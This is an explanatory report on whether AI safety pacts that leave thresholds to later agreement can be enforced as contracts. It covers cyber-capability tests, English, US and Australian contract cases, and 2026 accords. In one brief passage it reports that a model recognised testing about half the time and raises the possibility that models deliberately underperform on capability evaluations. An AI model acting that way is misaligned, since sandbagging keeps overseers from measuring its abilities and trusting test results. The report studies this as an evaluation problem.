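# Enforcing promises to agree AI safety thresholds later

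## What it means to leave a safety threshold to later agreement

A safety threshold is a measurable point, such as a test score or an estimated level of risk, at which the developer of an AI system must stop, add safeguards or submit to review. Governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have signed joint commitments about safety thresholds. In this report, a pact is any such commitment, whether or not it is a legal contract. In some pacts, the signatories promise to set a threshold in later talks, and this is called a deferred threshold. For example, signatories of the US administration's AI accord promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

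The simplest way to leave a safety threshold to later agreement is what lawyers call an agreement to agree, a promise to settle a term by future agreement with no other way of settling it. Businesses have long made such promises about rents and prices, so most of the relevant law predates AI. A safety threshold is a new kind of open term, and it is harder to specify than a rent.

### The number, the test and the consequence

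The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a 32-step attack without human help. Its success rate is the share of tries in which it completes the whole attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, each failed all 10 tries. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

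A pact could turn this test into a threshold by requiring any developer whose model finishes the attack in more than 20% of tries to pass an outside audit before training the model further. This rule sets a number (20%), a test (The Last Ones, run in a particular way) and a consequence (no more training without an audit). Signatories can leave any of these to be agreed later.

A number means little until the parties have also agreed on the test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the OpenAI model had an average success rate of 59% on a benchmark called CyScenarioBench but solved none of the "Elite" challenges on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model would have exceeded a 50% limit on CyScenarioBench but not on the Elite tier of FrontierCyber.

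Naming the test is not enough either, because the result depends on how the testers run it. Anterola and colleagues note gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones when the model's budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no sign of a plateau. A developer could therefore stay under the limit by testing on a small budget. The number of tries matters as much. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so ten tries cannot settle whether a model is above 20%. Published results already disagree. Anterola and colleagues report 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, whereas Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports 3 in 10. If a rate of more than 20% triggered an audit, GPT-5.5 would need one only under the second result.

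To avoid arguing over a percentage, Anterola and colleagues propose that their lowest threshold apply as soon as a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, on a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of tries chosen beforehand. To guard against one noisy result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement, so the rule amounts to "at least one success in *n* tries" and its strictness depends mostly on *n*. A model with a true success rate *p* meets the threshold with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true rate of 5%, that is 40% with ten tries and 92% with fifty. If signatories agreed this rule but not the number of tries, they would still be leaving the threshold to later agreement.

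The consequence of reaching a threshold can be left just as open. An audit clause may not say who audits, whether training may continue in the meantime, or what happens if the auditor is not satisfied. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold, which is defined in words, not as a number. OpenAI explained in September that it had then held back some larger training runs, and had restarted the main one on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. The consequence was serious, but the company set the conditions for ending it.

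### Why signatories put it off

Part of the reason is that the tests are immature. AISI spent five months on a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, describes the same problem with public benchmarks, where the co-founder of one security firm said that its agents beat all of them within four weeks. Signatories who had chosen Zero Energy as a threshold that no model would reach before 2027 would have been proved wrong in 2026.

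It is also unclear what crossing such a line proves. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards switched off and with no human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A lab that wanted a lenient threshold could cite these conditions, while one that wanted a strict threshold could reply that AISI regards the results as a minimum and that more money or a human helper would probably raise them.

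Models may also detect that they are being tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that Astra could tell around half the time. This matters most for tests of good behaviour. It affects a test of hacking skill only if the model deliberately underperforms, but a drafter can't assume that no model ever will.

Companies do not yet measure the same thing. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm is likely, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A more basic problem, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, is that company thresholds often do not make clear whether the user is a novice or an expert, which greatly affects whether a model crosses them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers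 also measure added risk against different baselines.

Rapid AI progress makes all of this worse. On The Last Ones, the best recorded result rose from zero to 6 in 10 between February and April 2026. AISI has found that the length of hacking task a model can finish alone doubles within months, but it cautions that this evidence doesn't show when models will reach any specific threshold. By the time the parties sign an agreement, models may have already passed a threshold that looked remote when drafting began.

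Even with perfect tests, rivals would have trouble agreeing on a number, because the lab with the strongest model would reach it first and have to pay for the audit and the delay while the others catch up. Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (September 2026) that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all wanted AI development to slow, but that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. OpenAI has also called for common industry standards so that careful companies do not lose out, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Each lab can sincerely want a common threshold and still prefer one that its own next model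 will not reach, and deferring the choice lets them all sign in the meantime.

A threshold left to later agreement may never be set. Anthropic's safety policy once said that the exact threshold for cyberattack capabilities was "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues point out that the February 2026 version dropped the category without settling the threshold. Anthropic could have settled it without persuading a rival. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similarly open-ended commitment from OpenAI to keep developing threat models and capability measurements for its "Research Categories", areas of risk for which that work is unfinished.

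### Incomplete contracts

Economists call an agreement with gaps an incomplete contract. A complete contract would set out each party's rights and duties in every possible future, and no real contract does. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, traces the study of incomplete contracts to Herbert Simon, who in 1951 modelled employment as a worker's agreement to do a job without a list of every task it will involve. Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman, John Moore and others later worked out what such gaps mean for ownership and control.

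Cullen O'Keefe's 2019 report *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* applied these ideas to AI before pacts of the present kind existed. It gives several reasons why parties leave gaps in agreements. Negotiating takes time, money and goodwill, people foresee the future badly, and the parties may not know how a court would apply a precise term. O'Keefe borrows an example from the legal scholar Richard Craswell, in which the ideal contract would excuse a seller whose costs rise by more than 127%. That figure helps only if a court can measure the seller's costs, and often it can't. The same problem applies to a hacking test that a lab runs on its own computers, on a model nobody else has seen.

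Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, whose work Rinehart explains, separate the cost of writing precise terms from the cost of proving a breach afterwards. In their model, even a tiny writing cost makes vague terms the best choice. Each new grade of performance needs a rule distinguishing it from all the others, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of grades, while the gain from each extra grade shrinks. The cost of proving a breach, by contrast, favours precision. The model concerns one party paying another, which differs from rival labs restraining one another. Still, it suggests that signatories have a better excuse for postponing the threshold number, which is hard to negotiate, than for staying vague about who runs the test and who sees the results.

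O'Keefe also distinguishes not knowing which of several known outcomes will occur, as with a coin toss, from not knowing the possible outcomes, as with a die with an unknown number of sides. Parties can write a rule for each side of the coin, but not for the die. AI thresholds look much more like the die, because a drafter in 2024 could have guessed at future scores on the tests of the day but had no way to list the tests that would be in use in 2026.

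O'Keefe proposes that the parties bind themselves now to a decision that someone will make later, with better information, and that they set limits on that decision in advance. The limits are there because a court must be able to tell what the parties promised and whether they broke that promise. Lawyers call this requirement certainty, and American lawyers also call it definiteness.

### The legal vocabulary

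A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that the law will enforce. Usually one side makes an offer, the other accepts it, and both intend to be legally bound. English and US law also generally require each side to give something in return.

A breach is a failure to do what the contract requires, when it requires it. Fault usually doesn't matter. O'Keefe quotes the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, under which a party owes damages for breach even if it did nothing wrong and the promise turned out harder to keep than it expected.

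Damages are money that a court orders the party in breach to pay. A court can also order a party to do what it promised (specific performance) or issue an injunction, which typically forbids a party to do something. A lab that wants a rival to stop training will care much more about such an order than about money.

In common-law systems, such as those of England, the United States and Australia, judges have built most of contract law through their decisions, and lower courts must follow the decisions of higher courts. In civil-law systems, such as those of Germany and France, judges start from a written code. The difference matters for remedies because common-law courts normally award damages and only exceptionally order a party to perform, whereas in civil-law systems a party can generally demand performance.

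### Labs A, B and C

Labs A, B and C are invented, and so is their pact. All three train frontier models. They have already agreed on an autonomous-hacking test, including the token budget and the number of tries, and on the consequence of a high score, which is an outside audit. Only the number is missing. Their lawyers have drafted the clause in three versions:

- Version 1, the bare promise: "The labs will agree by 30 June 2027 the test success rate above which none of them will continue training a model without an outside audit."
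- Version 2, the promise with a criterion, adds: "The rate must be low enough that a model scoring below it could not, without human help, reliably break into a company network with ordinary defences."
- Version 3, the promise with an expert, adds to the bare promise: "If the labs have not agreed by that date, the president of the professional body named in this pact will appoint an independent expert to set the rate, and the labs will accept that rate as binding."

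The bare promise to agree on a threshold later depends entirely on the talks. O'Keefe warns that parties can negotiate honestly and still fail, and that their bargaining power may shift between signing and negotiating. If lab A has pulled well ahead by the spring of 2027, it has less reason to accept a low threshold than it had when it signed.

The criterion is what O'Keefe calls a standard. It sets no figure but gives people a basis for argument. Two honest engineers could read "reliably" and "ordinary defences" differently and arrive at figures of 5% and 30%.

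The expert version uses expert determination, in which an outsider settles the open term and the result binds the parties. Companies often use it for valuations and technical disputes. The clause names an appointing body instead of a person because, as O'Keefe notes, an expert chosen years ahead may have died, retired or developed a conflict of interest by the time the parties need a decision.

Suppose 30 June 2027 passes without agreement. Lab B has proposed a threshold of 10% and lab C 40%, and lab A has responded to neither. In July, lab A's newest model completes the attack in 25% of its tries, and lab A keeps training it without an audit.

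## Which AI pacts leave thresholds open, and whether they are contracts

Labs B and C can sue lab A for breach of contract only if the three labs made a contract. Before a judge considers the missing threshold number, B and C have to show that all three labs intended their promises to be legally binding and that each gave something in return. Most of the pacts that AI companies and governments have joined lack that intention, so a court would probably never reach the question of where their thresholds should lie.

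### Intention to be legally bound

English judges ask whether a reasonable observer of the parties' words and conduct would conclude that they meant to make a contract, a test the UK Supreme Court restated in *RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2010). What a chief executive privately thought therefore does not settle whether there is a contract, whether they regarded a signing ceremony as publicity or sincerely meant to keep every promise.

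English judges presume that businesses dealing with one another intend legal consequences, and the side that denies it carries a heavy burden. In *Edwards v Skyways* (1964), an airline had promised an "ex gratia" payment, meaning one made as a favour, to a pilot it was making redundant. The airline argued that the phrase ruled out a contract, but the judge held that it showed only that the airline did not admit that it already owed the money. The case is relevant to AI pacts because people most often describe them as "voluntary". Every contract is voluntary in that nobody forces the parties to enter it, so the word doesn't by itself show that they were free to walk away afterwards.

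Clearer words do displace the presumption. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), two English paper makers had given a New York firm exclusive rights to sell their carbon tissue paper in North America. The parties wrote that the document was not "a formal or legal agreement", that courts in neither country would have jurisdiction, and that they "honourably" pledged themselves to it. The paper makers later ended the arrangement without notice. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, gave effect to this wording, now called an honour clause, and refused to enforce the exclusive rights. It did enforce the orders that the paper makers had already accepted. By the same reasoning, a developer that hires an auditor under a non-binding pact still has an ordinary contract with the auditor.

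A statement of policy can also be non-binding without an honour clause. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent company refused to guarantee a bank's loan to its tin-trading subsidiary. It wrote instead that "it is our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary could always meet its debts to the bank. The tin market collapsed in 1985, the subsidiary failed, and the bank sued the parent. The trial judge found for the bank, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the parent had truthfully described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it. The bank had also asked for a guarantee and settled for less, which counted against it because it showed that both sides knew what a binding promise looked like. A developer that writes "our policy is to pause at this threshold" has probably also described its current policy without promising to keep it.

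Background can also show that an agreement is not a contract, even when organisations bargained hard and signed detailed terms. Ford sued two unions in 1969 over strikes that broke their collective agreements. The judge found that neither side had intended the agreements to be enforceable in court, because much of the wording was aspirational and most people in British industrial relations at the time assumed such agreements were not contracts. Anyone who tries to enforce an AI pact will face a similar argument, since officials, journalists and many of the companies describe these pacts as commitments without legal force.

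Australian judges are warier of presumptions. In *Ermogenous v Greek Orthodox Community of SA* (2002), the High Court said that the claimant must prove intention from all the circumstances. An older case, *Australian Woollen Mills v Commonwealth* (1954), suggests that it can be hard to hold a government to a pact. A manufacturer sued after the federal government stopped paying subsidies it had announced for manufacturers who bought wool for use in Australia. The manufacturer lost because the High Court read the announcement as a policy, not as an offer that manufacturers could accept by buying wool.

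US law differs slightly. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a promise can be binding even if neither side thought about legal consequences, but a party can prevent a contract from forming by making clear that it does not want them. The federal appeals court for New York gave a widely used list of factors in *Winston v Mediafare* (1985), where the parties' lawyers had negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit but the parties never completed a signed agreement. The court considered whether either side had expressly reserved the right not to be bound without a signed document, whether anyone had begun to perform, whether the parties had agreed on all the terms, and whether people usually put this kind of deal in writing. It decided there was no settlement.

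These factors help most when the signature is missing. AI pacts are usually signed but missing terms, so the third factor matters most. In the United States, an open threshold therefore hurts a claimant in two ways, because it makes the promise harder to apply and is evidence that the parties had not finished making a deal.

### What each signatory gives in return

Lawyers call what each side gives in return "consideration", and it doesn't have to be money. If lab A promises lab B that it will stop at a threshold and lab B promises the same, each promise is consideration for the other.

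This works among any number of parties, even if they never negotiate with one another directly. The leading English example is *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), which arose from a yacht regatta on the Clyde in 1894, where the *Satanita* struck and sank Lord Dunraven's *Valkyrie*. Each owner had written only to the club's secretary, agreeing to follow the racing rules, which made a yacht at fault pay for all the damage. The House of Lords found that by doing so the owners had made a contract with each other, and the owner of the *Satanita* had to pay in full instead of a lower sum fixed by statute. An AI standards body could create a contract among its members in the same way if each applied to join on the same rules.

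The exchange fails if a promise leaves the person making it free to do nothing, which American lawyers call an illusory promise. "We will stop at whatever threshold we choose, and may change it whenever we like" is close to this. A company that promises to go on doing what it already does has still given up the freedom to stop, so its promise counts as part of an exchange. A company that makes a pledge to the public at large may not be exchanging promises with anyone. French and German law do not require consideration, so the dispute there would mostly be about whether the company intended to be bound.

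The three labs' invented pact passes both tests. The labs are businesses, their lawyers drafted the clause, and each lab promised the other two that it "will" agree a number. A judge would presume that they meant any of the three versions to be binding. If the lawyers had added an honour clause or headed the document "statement of shared policy", labs B and C would probably lose without the court needing to consider the missing number.

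### Seoul: each company sets its own threshold

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies signed first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and others joined later. Each committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework was to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds, which is stronger than anything about stopping in the 2026 pacts.

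The Seoul text uses a weaker verb, "should", for how each company chooses its thresholds. They should reflect input from trusted actors such as home governments, and should come with an explanation. No company has to agree on a threshold with anyone else, so the text leaves each one to set its own.

By late 2025 the research organisation METR had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, some of which, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, had written theirs before Seoul. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published threshold if the threshold is precise enough. But the Seoul signatories described their commitments as voluntary and reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unfinished cyberattack category is consistent with those terms, as long as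 it gave its reasons. A judge would probably find no contract in the Seoul text, both because of the word "voluntary" in this setting and because a signatory can rewrite the most important term by itself.

### The White House Accord and its December milestones

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

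The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to prevent models from hacking into systems. The signatories set no level of risk at which a company must stop or slow down. They agreed to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but set no deadline for finishing. The text also provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

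The best argument that this is a contract is that six large businesses signed the same document, and its closing passage reads "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That wording is firmer than the tin company's "it is our policy". A lawyer for one of the signatories could answer that the sentence is in the present tense and follows "we believe", so it reports the companies' attitude. The document also states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws and regulations later, which fits a statement of good practice better than an enforceable bargain.

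On the day of the signing, Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump's phrase resembles an honour clause, but the parties in *Rose and Frank* put theirs in the document, whereas he was speaking at a press conference, so a court might give his words less weight. They still show how one signatory presented the deal to the public while several others stood beside him.

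The phrase might not protect the companies everywhere. In 2007 France's highest civil court held the clothing chain Camaïeu to a letter in which it had undertaken "morally" not to copy the products of a rival, Créations Nelson. The court found that Camaïeu had deliberately and unequivocally chosen to bind itself. But that promise was clear and made to one named competitor. An undertaking to meet and establish standards is far less definite, and nothing suggests that French law governs the Accord.

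The Accord is probably not a contract, though a US court applying the *Winston* factors would find evidence on both sides. The parties signed it, and some may already have begun to perform. But NEPM notes that the companies were already taking several of the steps or had promised them before, so performing them is little evidence of a contract. The open standards also suggest that the deal was unfinished.

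On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and set dates. According to the White House account quoted by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December. By the same day the companies are to announce how they will put in place controls that monitor their models' alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, carries a longer quotation, in which the companies promise to announce "a roadmap and timeline". By 31 January 2027 each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord, and the signatories "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls".

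The companies' wording makes these promises hard to enforce. They only "aim" to hold a committee meeting by 31 January, which at most obliges them to try, though a judge could easily tell whether the meeting took place by then. They "committed" to "minimum internal standards", but that promise is the hardest to check because the standards have no stated content.

The word "internal" also suggests that each company writes its own standards. Google could adopt strict ones and xAI lenient ones, and both would meet the deadline. On this reading, the companies have not promised to agree on anything with each other, so there is no common threshold for a court to fill in. A company would break the promise only if it had no standards at all on 31 January.

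This account also comes from a press statement by the White House, which was itself a participant. The statement is evidence of what the companies agreed, but a company could dispute it, and a claimant would want minutes, emails or a signed copy. English judges may look at what parties did afterwards when they decide whether a contract exists. A company that publicly confirms the dates, or reports to the White House that it has met them, would therefore strengthen the case against itself, although dates alone don't turn a political commitment into a contract.

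### The Paris Declaration: a common framework with no date

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026 comes closest to the three labs' promise. Its signatories want one shared framework rather than a separate one for each company. According to the text on the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) page, policy makers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. This framework "would be supported by" common technical standards and testing methods that keep up with the models. The declaration sets no date for any of this and no procedure to follow if the signatories cannot agree.

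The Dutch page lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. The Dutch list is better evidence because a signing government published it, but the disagreement would matter in a contract case, where a claimant has to prove who the parties are. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

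The verbs in the text vary a great deal in strength. Developers "commit" to put in place ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and that promise needs no later agreement. They also "commit" to disclose known risks, and to support outside evaluation where appropriate and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements", which leaves a company a good deal of room to continue as before. They only "acknowledge" the dangers of people removing safeguards from models with downloadable weights. The signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports.

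In one clause, the signatories commit to comply strictly with rigorous safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. If an authority later publishes a threshold, the promise becomes definite without a new deal between the companies. This is similar to the expert clause in the labs' third version, except that the outsider is a regulator. If the clause were drafted as a contract, it would have to specify which authority is competent when a company trains in one country and sells in thirty. The clause would add most where a national standard is only guidance, because companies have to obey binding law anyway.

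A court would probably still find no contract. Heads of state and government signed alongside the companies, and the Dutch government classifies the text as a "diplomatic statement". The main promise commits broad categories ("policy makers, researchers and developers") rather than named parties who owe each other something, and it includes researchers although no research body is on the Dutch list of signatories. Governments can bind themselves to one another by treaty under international law, but nothing in the declaration's wording suggests that they meant to do so here.

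### A planned standards body and the Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, "without government oversight". According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the labs had first wanted federal oversight but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports did not describe its enforcement powers.

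The labs based the plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, can fine and expel its members, partly because they agree to its rules when they join and partly because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to be members. The labs can agree to rules by contract, but they can't make membership compulsory without a statute, so a lab that disliked a threshold could resign or never join.

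A plan to launch a body is not a contract, and nobody could sue if the labs abandoned it. But of all these initiatives, it is the most likely to lead to a contract. Members would have to apply, accept a rulebook and probably pay fees, and applying on common terms can create duties between members, as it did in the yacht race. Deferring a threshold to the authority would then work like the labs' expert clause, with a standing committee in place of the expert. A rulebook that sets thresholds for rivals would also raise questions under competition law.

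The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are at the other extreme. Most of the ten principles are broad statements, such as that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran confidential talks afterwards. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part.

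Under the principles, absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need an international agreement, according to a passage that Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) takes from the Guardian. This leaves the most important limits to governments and sets no date. One possible occasion is the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Helping to draft the principles does not commit a company to obey any limit in the meantime.

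Intention is easy to judge here. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped with the wording and that the BBC said they agreed to it, but that none formally signed. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, found no list of signatories. Royal sources said that the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception. Conduct can sometimes make a contract, but no reasonable observer would take attending this reception as a promise to the other guests.

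### The pacts side by side

| Pact | Deferred item, and who settles it | Deadline | Binding language | Contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds for intolerable risk; each company alone | February 2025, to publish a framework | "undertake", "will", "commit not to"; "should" for how to choose thresholds; voluntary | No. Each company can change its own threshold |
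| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Standards and best practices; the companies, in regular meetings | None | "are committed to doing this" | Probably not. Key terms are open, and Trump called it "morally binding" |
| White House milestones, 3 December 2026 | Minimum internal standards and a roadmap for controls; apparently each company alone | 31 December 2026 for the roadmap, team and auditor; 31 January 2027 for the standards and board meeting | "committed to" for the standards; "will aim to" for the board meeting | Probably not. The published account is the White House's |
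| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Common evaluation and risk framework; governments, researchers and developers | None | "are committed to establishing"; "would be supported by" | No. A diplomatic statement |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Testing, incident and auditor standards; the new body | Launch hoped for by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | None yet | Not yet. Membership terms could be one |
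| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Limits on bioweapons, self-replication and attacks on critical systems; governments, by international agreement | None | "should"; no signatures | No |

### Whether voluntary pacts are empty

Critics conclude from verdicts like these that voluntary commitments are not enough. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The French group CeSIA said that the Paris text lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries principles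 but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on security testing, information sharing and the labelling of AI-generated content. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024). Declining to comment doesn't mean a company has abandoned its promise, but a pact that relies mainly on a government's goodwill is weaker when the government changes, a problem a contract would not have had.

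The same article also contains evidence for the other side. Google and Salesforce had published progress reports, and MIT Technology Review had found progress on red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws), cybersecurity and watermarking, though less on public reporting of what the models could do. FedScoop adds that it is unclear whether the companies did this because of the pledge, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much they would have done anyway.

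Defenders of voluntary pacts mostly argue that they can lead to firmer arrangements. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the Accord "charts a path toward a self-regulation standard", while leaving other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, sees it as balancing regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. The Accord's signatories left room for later laws.

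The voluntary Seoul commitments were one influence on a binding law. In September 2025, sixteen months after Seoul, California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, which is close to what the companies had promised at Seoul. Some companies had frameworks before Seoul, but by the time of the law a dozen were already doing what it required, and it is much easier for legislators to require an existing practice than to invent one.

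The law made publication compulsory but let each developer set its own threshold. The Seoul route has therefore produced documents that people can compare, but not yet a common number. Developers also measure different things, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do for cyber risk, so their separate frameworks would not necessarily converge with time. The Paris promise of a common framework is more ambitious than Seoul on this point, while the December promise of internal standards is less ambitious.

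Voluntary commitments can also matter politically, and in legal disputes outside contract law. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues that once a company has publicly endorsed a principle, journalists, campaigners and regulators can compare its later conduct with that principle. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deception of its customers. In a negligence case, a claimant can use standards the industry has published as evidence of what reasonable care required of the developer. If the Accord's meetings produce a written standard for containing models during tests, a person whose systems a model later damages may be able to rely on it in court, even though the companies that wrote it could not sue each other over it.

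## When a court can supply a missing threshold

Although a judge would presume that labs A, B and C meant their pact to be binding, lab A can argue that it cannot have crossed a threshold that nobody set. A contract's terms must also be certain, and under section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, they are certain enough if they give a court a basis for finding a breach and choosing a remedy. According to a course outline from NYU Law, the parties need not settle every essential term when they sign, as long as they agree on a way to make the terms definite before anyone has to perform.

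The three labs have left only the number open. Whether a court can supply it depends mostly on what they wrote about setting it themselves.

### Why a bare promise to agree fails

The leading English case, the House of Lords' *May & Butcher Ltd v The King (Note)* (1934), arose from the government's sale of surplus tents after the First World War. In June 1921 the official in charge confirmed the sale to May & Butcher of all the old tents and tent equipment that became available by the end of the year. A later letter extended the arrangement to March 1923. The firm agreed to pay a £1,000 deposit. The two sides left prices, payment dates and delivery periods to be agreed later, and promised to take disputes to arbitration. In 1922 the official rejected the firm's proposals, and the government said it no longer considered itself bound.

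The firm sued and lost. It had a respectable argument, because under the Sale of Goods Act 1893 a buyer had to pay a reasonable price if the contract did not determine one. Viscount Dunedin answered that the Act dealt with contracts that did not mention price. These parties had written that they would agree the price themselves, so a court that imposed a reasonable price would be contradicting them. The odd result is that a buyer and seller who promise to agree on a price may have no contract, even though they could have had one if they had forgotten about the price.

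Dunedin accepted that the parties could let someone else set a price, because they would then have nothing left to agree between themselves. But he thought there would be no contract if that person refused or was unable to act.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took a similar approach in *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen, Inc. v. Schumacher* (1981). A landlord had let a shop for five years from 1973, at a rent that rose from $500 to $650 a month. The tenant could renew for another five years at "annual rentals to be agreed upon". When the tenant tried to renew, the landlord wanted at least $900 a month. The tenant hired an appraiser, who put the market rent at $545.41, and asked for an order extending the lease at that rent or another reasonable one. An intermediate court was willing to set a reasonable rent if the tenant could show that the parties had not meant the lease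 to end if they failed to agree, but the Court of Appeals refused to set one.

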